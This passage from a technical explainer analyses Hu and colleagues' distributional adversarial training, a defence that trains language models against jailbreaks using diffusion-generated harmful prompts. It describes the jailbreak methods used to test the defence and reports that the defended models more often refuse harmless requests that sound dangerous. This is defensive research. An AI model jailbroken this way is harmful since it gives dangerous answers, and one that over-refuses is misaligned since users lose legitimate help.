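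$$R_{\mathrm{pop}}-R_{\mathrm{found}}=\underbrace{R_{\mathrm{pop}}-R_{\mathrm{emp}}}_{\text{coverage}}+\underbrace{R_{\mathrm{emp}}-R_{\mathrm{found}}}_{\text{local search}}.$$

Suppose the search finds an average loss of 0.2, the true worst cases around the training prompts average 0.3, and the average over all prompts is 1.5. A perfect search would remove only 0.1 of the 1.3 difference between 0.2 and 1.5. The other 1.2 comes from prompts that are not near any training prompt.

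Reducing the coverage error is global in a third sense, different from those of alignment terms and Lipschitz constants. Better coverage changes the training data, so local smoothing can be applied around more and better-placed points. It does not penalise the difference between distributions, and the features can still distinguish one kind of prompt from another.

The idea also applies to images. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that considerably improved adversarial robustness by training an image generator and adding its pictures to the training set.

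### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues' distributional adversarial training (DAT) generates the missing prompts with a diffusion language model. Unlike an ordinary language model, which predicts a response from a prompt, a diffusion language model learns the joint distribution of prompts and responses, so it can also propose prompts that fit a given response.

Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 kinds of harmful behaviour in an existing training set. They tried these prompts on the model they wanted to protect, had another model score the answers, and kept the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, giving 1,600 training prompts.

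The second part is continuous adversarial training. Words cannot change by a small amount, but a language model first turns each token, a word or part of one, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The search adds a perturbation $\delta$ to these embeddings. With $y$ for the harmful response and $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for a refusal, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x+\delta)}\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{ret}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_\theta)\big].$$

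The outer expectation averages over prompts, and the maximum finds a harmful perturbation of each. If the model gives the harmful response a probability of 0.02 and the refusal 0.5, the logarithm of their ratio is −3.2. A perturbation that changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.1 raises this value to 0.7, and training then pushes it back down. The last term keeps the new model's predictions on a set of ordinary conversations, $D_{\mathrm{ret}}$, close to those of the original model $p_{\theta_0}$. Without this term, the model could learn to refuse everything.

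The permitted set $\Delta$ is only loosely local. Hu and colleagues set the radius to $10^7$, which is no limit in practice, and instead restricted the search to 20 steps for one model and 40 for the other. A small value of this objective therefore does not identify a fixed ball in which the model is safe, whereas the local penalties for images do.

### The bound and its assumption

The theoretical case for DAT rests on a bound. Let $R_{\mathrm{diff}}$ be the robust risk when the diffusion model supplies the prompts, and let $q(x\mid y)$ be the true distribution of prompts for a harmful response $y$. Hu and colleagues assume that the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and that

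$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p_{\mathrm{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where TV is the total variation distance and $\varepsilon$ measures the generator's error instead of a perturbation radius. Then

$$|R_{\mathrm{pop}}-R_{\mathrm{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

The proof takes one response at a time. If a quantity lies between $-M$ and $M$, its averages under two distributions differ by at most $2M$ times their total variation distance. Averaging over the harmful responses gives the result.

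Since both risks lie between $-M$ and $M$, they differ by at most $2M$. The bound is therefore useful only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1, and measuring $\varepsilon$ requires knowing the true distribution. If 30% of real prompts were in languages that the generator never produces, $\varepsilon$ would be at least 0.3 and the bound at least $0.6M$. The theorem makes coverage a requirement on the generator but does not show that the generator meets it.

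Filtering is a further difficulty because the theorem concerns prompts drawn directly from the generator, while DAT trains on the most effective 1.6% (16 in every 1,000). The distribution of these selected prompts is at a total variation distance of about 0.984 from the generator's full distribution. Even with a perfect generator, the bound for them would be about $1.97M$, almost the trivial limit. The theorem explains why better coverage could help, but it does not guarantee the results of the method as Hu and colleagues ran it.

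### Results against training on fixed prompts

Hu and colleagues tested two openly available models from 2024, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on 100 harmful behaviours. They used five kinds of attack: optimised text, rewrites by another language model, random alterations, repeated attempts with the original request, and prompts from a diffusion model. The table shows the percentage of behaviours for which an attack on Llama3-8B succeeded, so lower is better. MixAT, an earlier defence, combines perturbations of embeddings with attacks on the text.

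| Training | Most successful of the first four attacks | Diffusion prompts | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous adversarial training, fixed prompts | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts without the local search | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% |

Each half of DAT leaves a different weakness when used alone. The local search on fixed prompts stops most of the first four attacks but not the diffusion prompts. Training on generated prompts does the reverse, and random alterations still succeed on 88% of behaviours. Either half alone leaves 88% of behaviours open to some attack, while the combination leaves 36%. These results support combining the two parts more clearly than GLOT-DR's do, because removing either part exposes a specific failure.

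But almost all of DAT's lead over training on fixed prompts comes from the diffusion attack, which generates its prompts by the same method as DAT's training data. On Llama3-8B, the results for the other four attacks don't establish which method is more robust. The individual success rates imply that at least one of these four succeeded on between 13% and 17% of behaviours after training on fixed prompts, and on between 8% and 18% after DAT. Hu and colleagues did not separately test prompts that were translated or rewritten in the past tense, although failures on such prompts motivated the work.

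The diffusion attack still exposes a weakness in the other defences. The prompts it generated for Llama3-8B also worked on other models more often than optimised text or random alterations did, which suggests that they exploit something the models share.

On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 93% of behaviours after training on fixed prompts, 75% after MixAT and 18% after DAT. On this model, MixAT did as well as DAT against the other four attacks, whose combined success was at most 7% after MixAT and at most 8% after DAT, compared with at least 14% after training on fixed prompts.

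However, the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B does not isolate the effect of the data, because DAT used 40 search steps per prompt and the baseline used 20. The longer search may explain some of the gain. On Llama3-8B, both methods used 20 steps but differed in learning rate, batch size and the weight on ordinary conversations. Hu and colleagues matched the total number of training updates.

Both DAT and training on fixed prompts also made the models less willing to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. On a test of such requests, Llama3-8B's score fell from 0.660 to 0.464 with either method, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 0.748 to 0.544 with fixed prompts and to 0.464 with DAT. Llama3-8B's general knowledge changed little. When Hu and colleagues varied the weight on ordinary conversations and the number of search steps, DAT resisted diffusion prompts better than the other methods when the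 models were similarly willing to answer.

### How many prompts, and which ones

If coverage explains the improvement, more prompts per behaviour should help. In a separate set of runs on Llama3-8B, Hu and colleagues increased the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, and the success rate of the diffusion attack fell from 54% to 22%. The model answered harmless requests about as often as before.

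The choice of prompts mattered at least as much. Hu and colleagues compared training on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 generated prompts for each behaviour with training on the 16 least effective. When the two resulting models answered harmless requests equally often, the first resisted the diffusion attack on 78% of behaviours and the second on 39%. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, which was still higher than training on 16 ineffective ones.

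Hu and colleagues conclude that the generated prompts must come from the region where natural requests tend to draw out harmful answers. Selection for difficulty would explain the result equally well, because keeping the prompts on which the unprotected model fails is itself a search for worst cases, among whole prompts instead of small changes to their embeddings. Under this explanation, DAT resembles ADA, which also adds hard examples to the training set, but DAT's examples come from a generator and can be much farther from the original data. Training on 16 prompts drawn at random from the 1,000 could distinguish the two explanations, because those prompts would follow the generator's distribution without being selected for difficulty.
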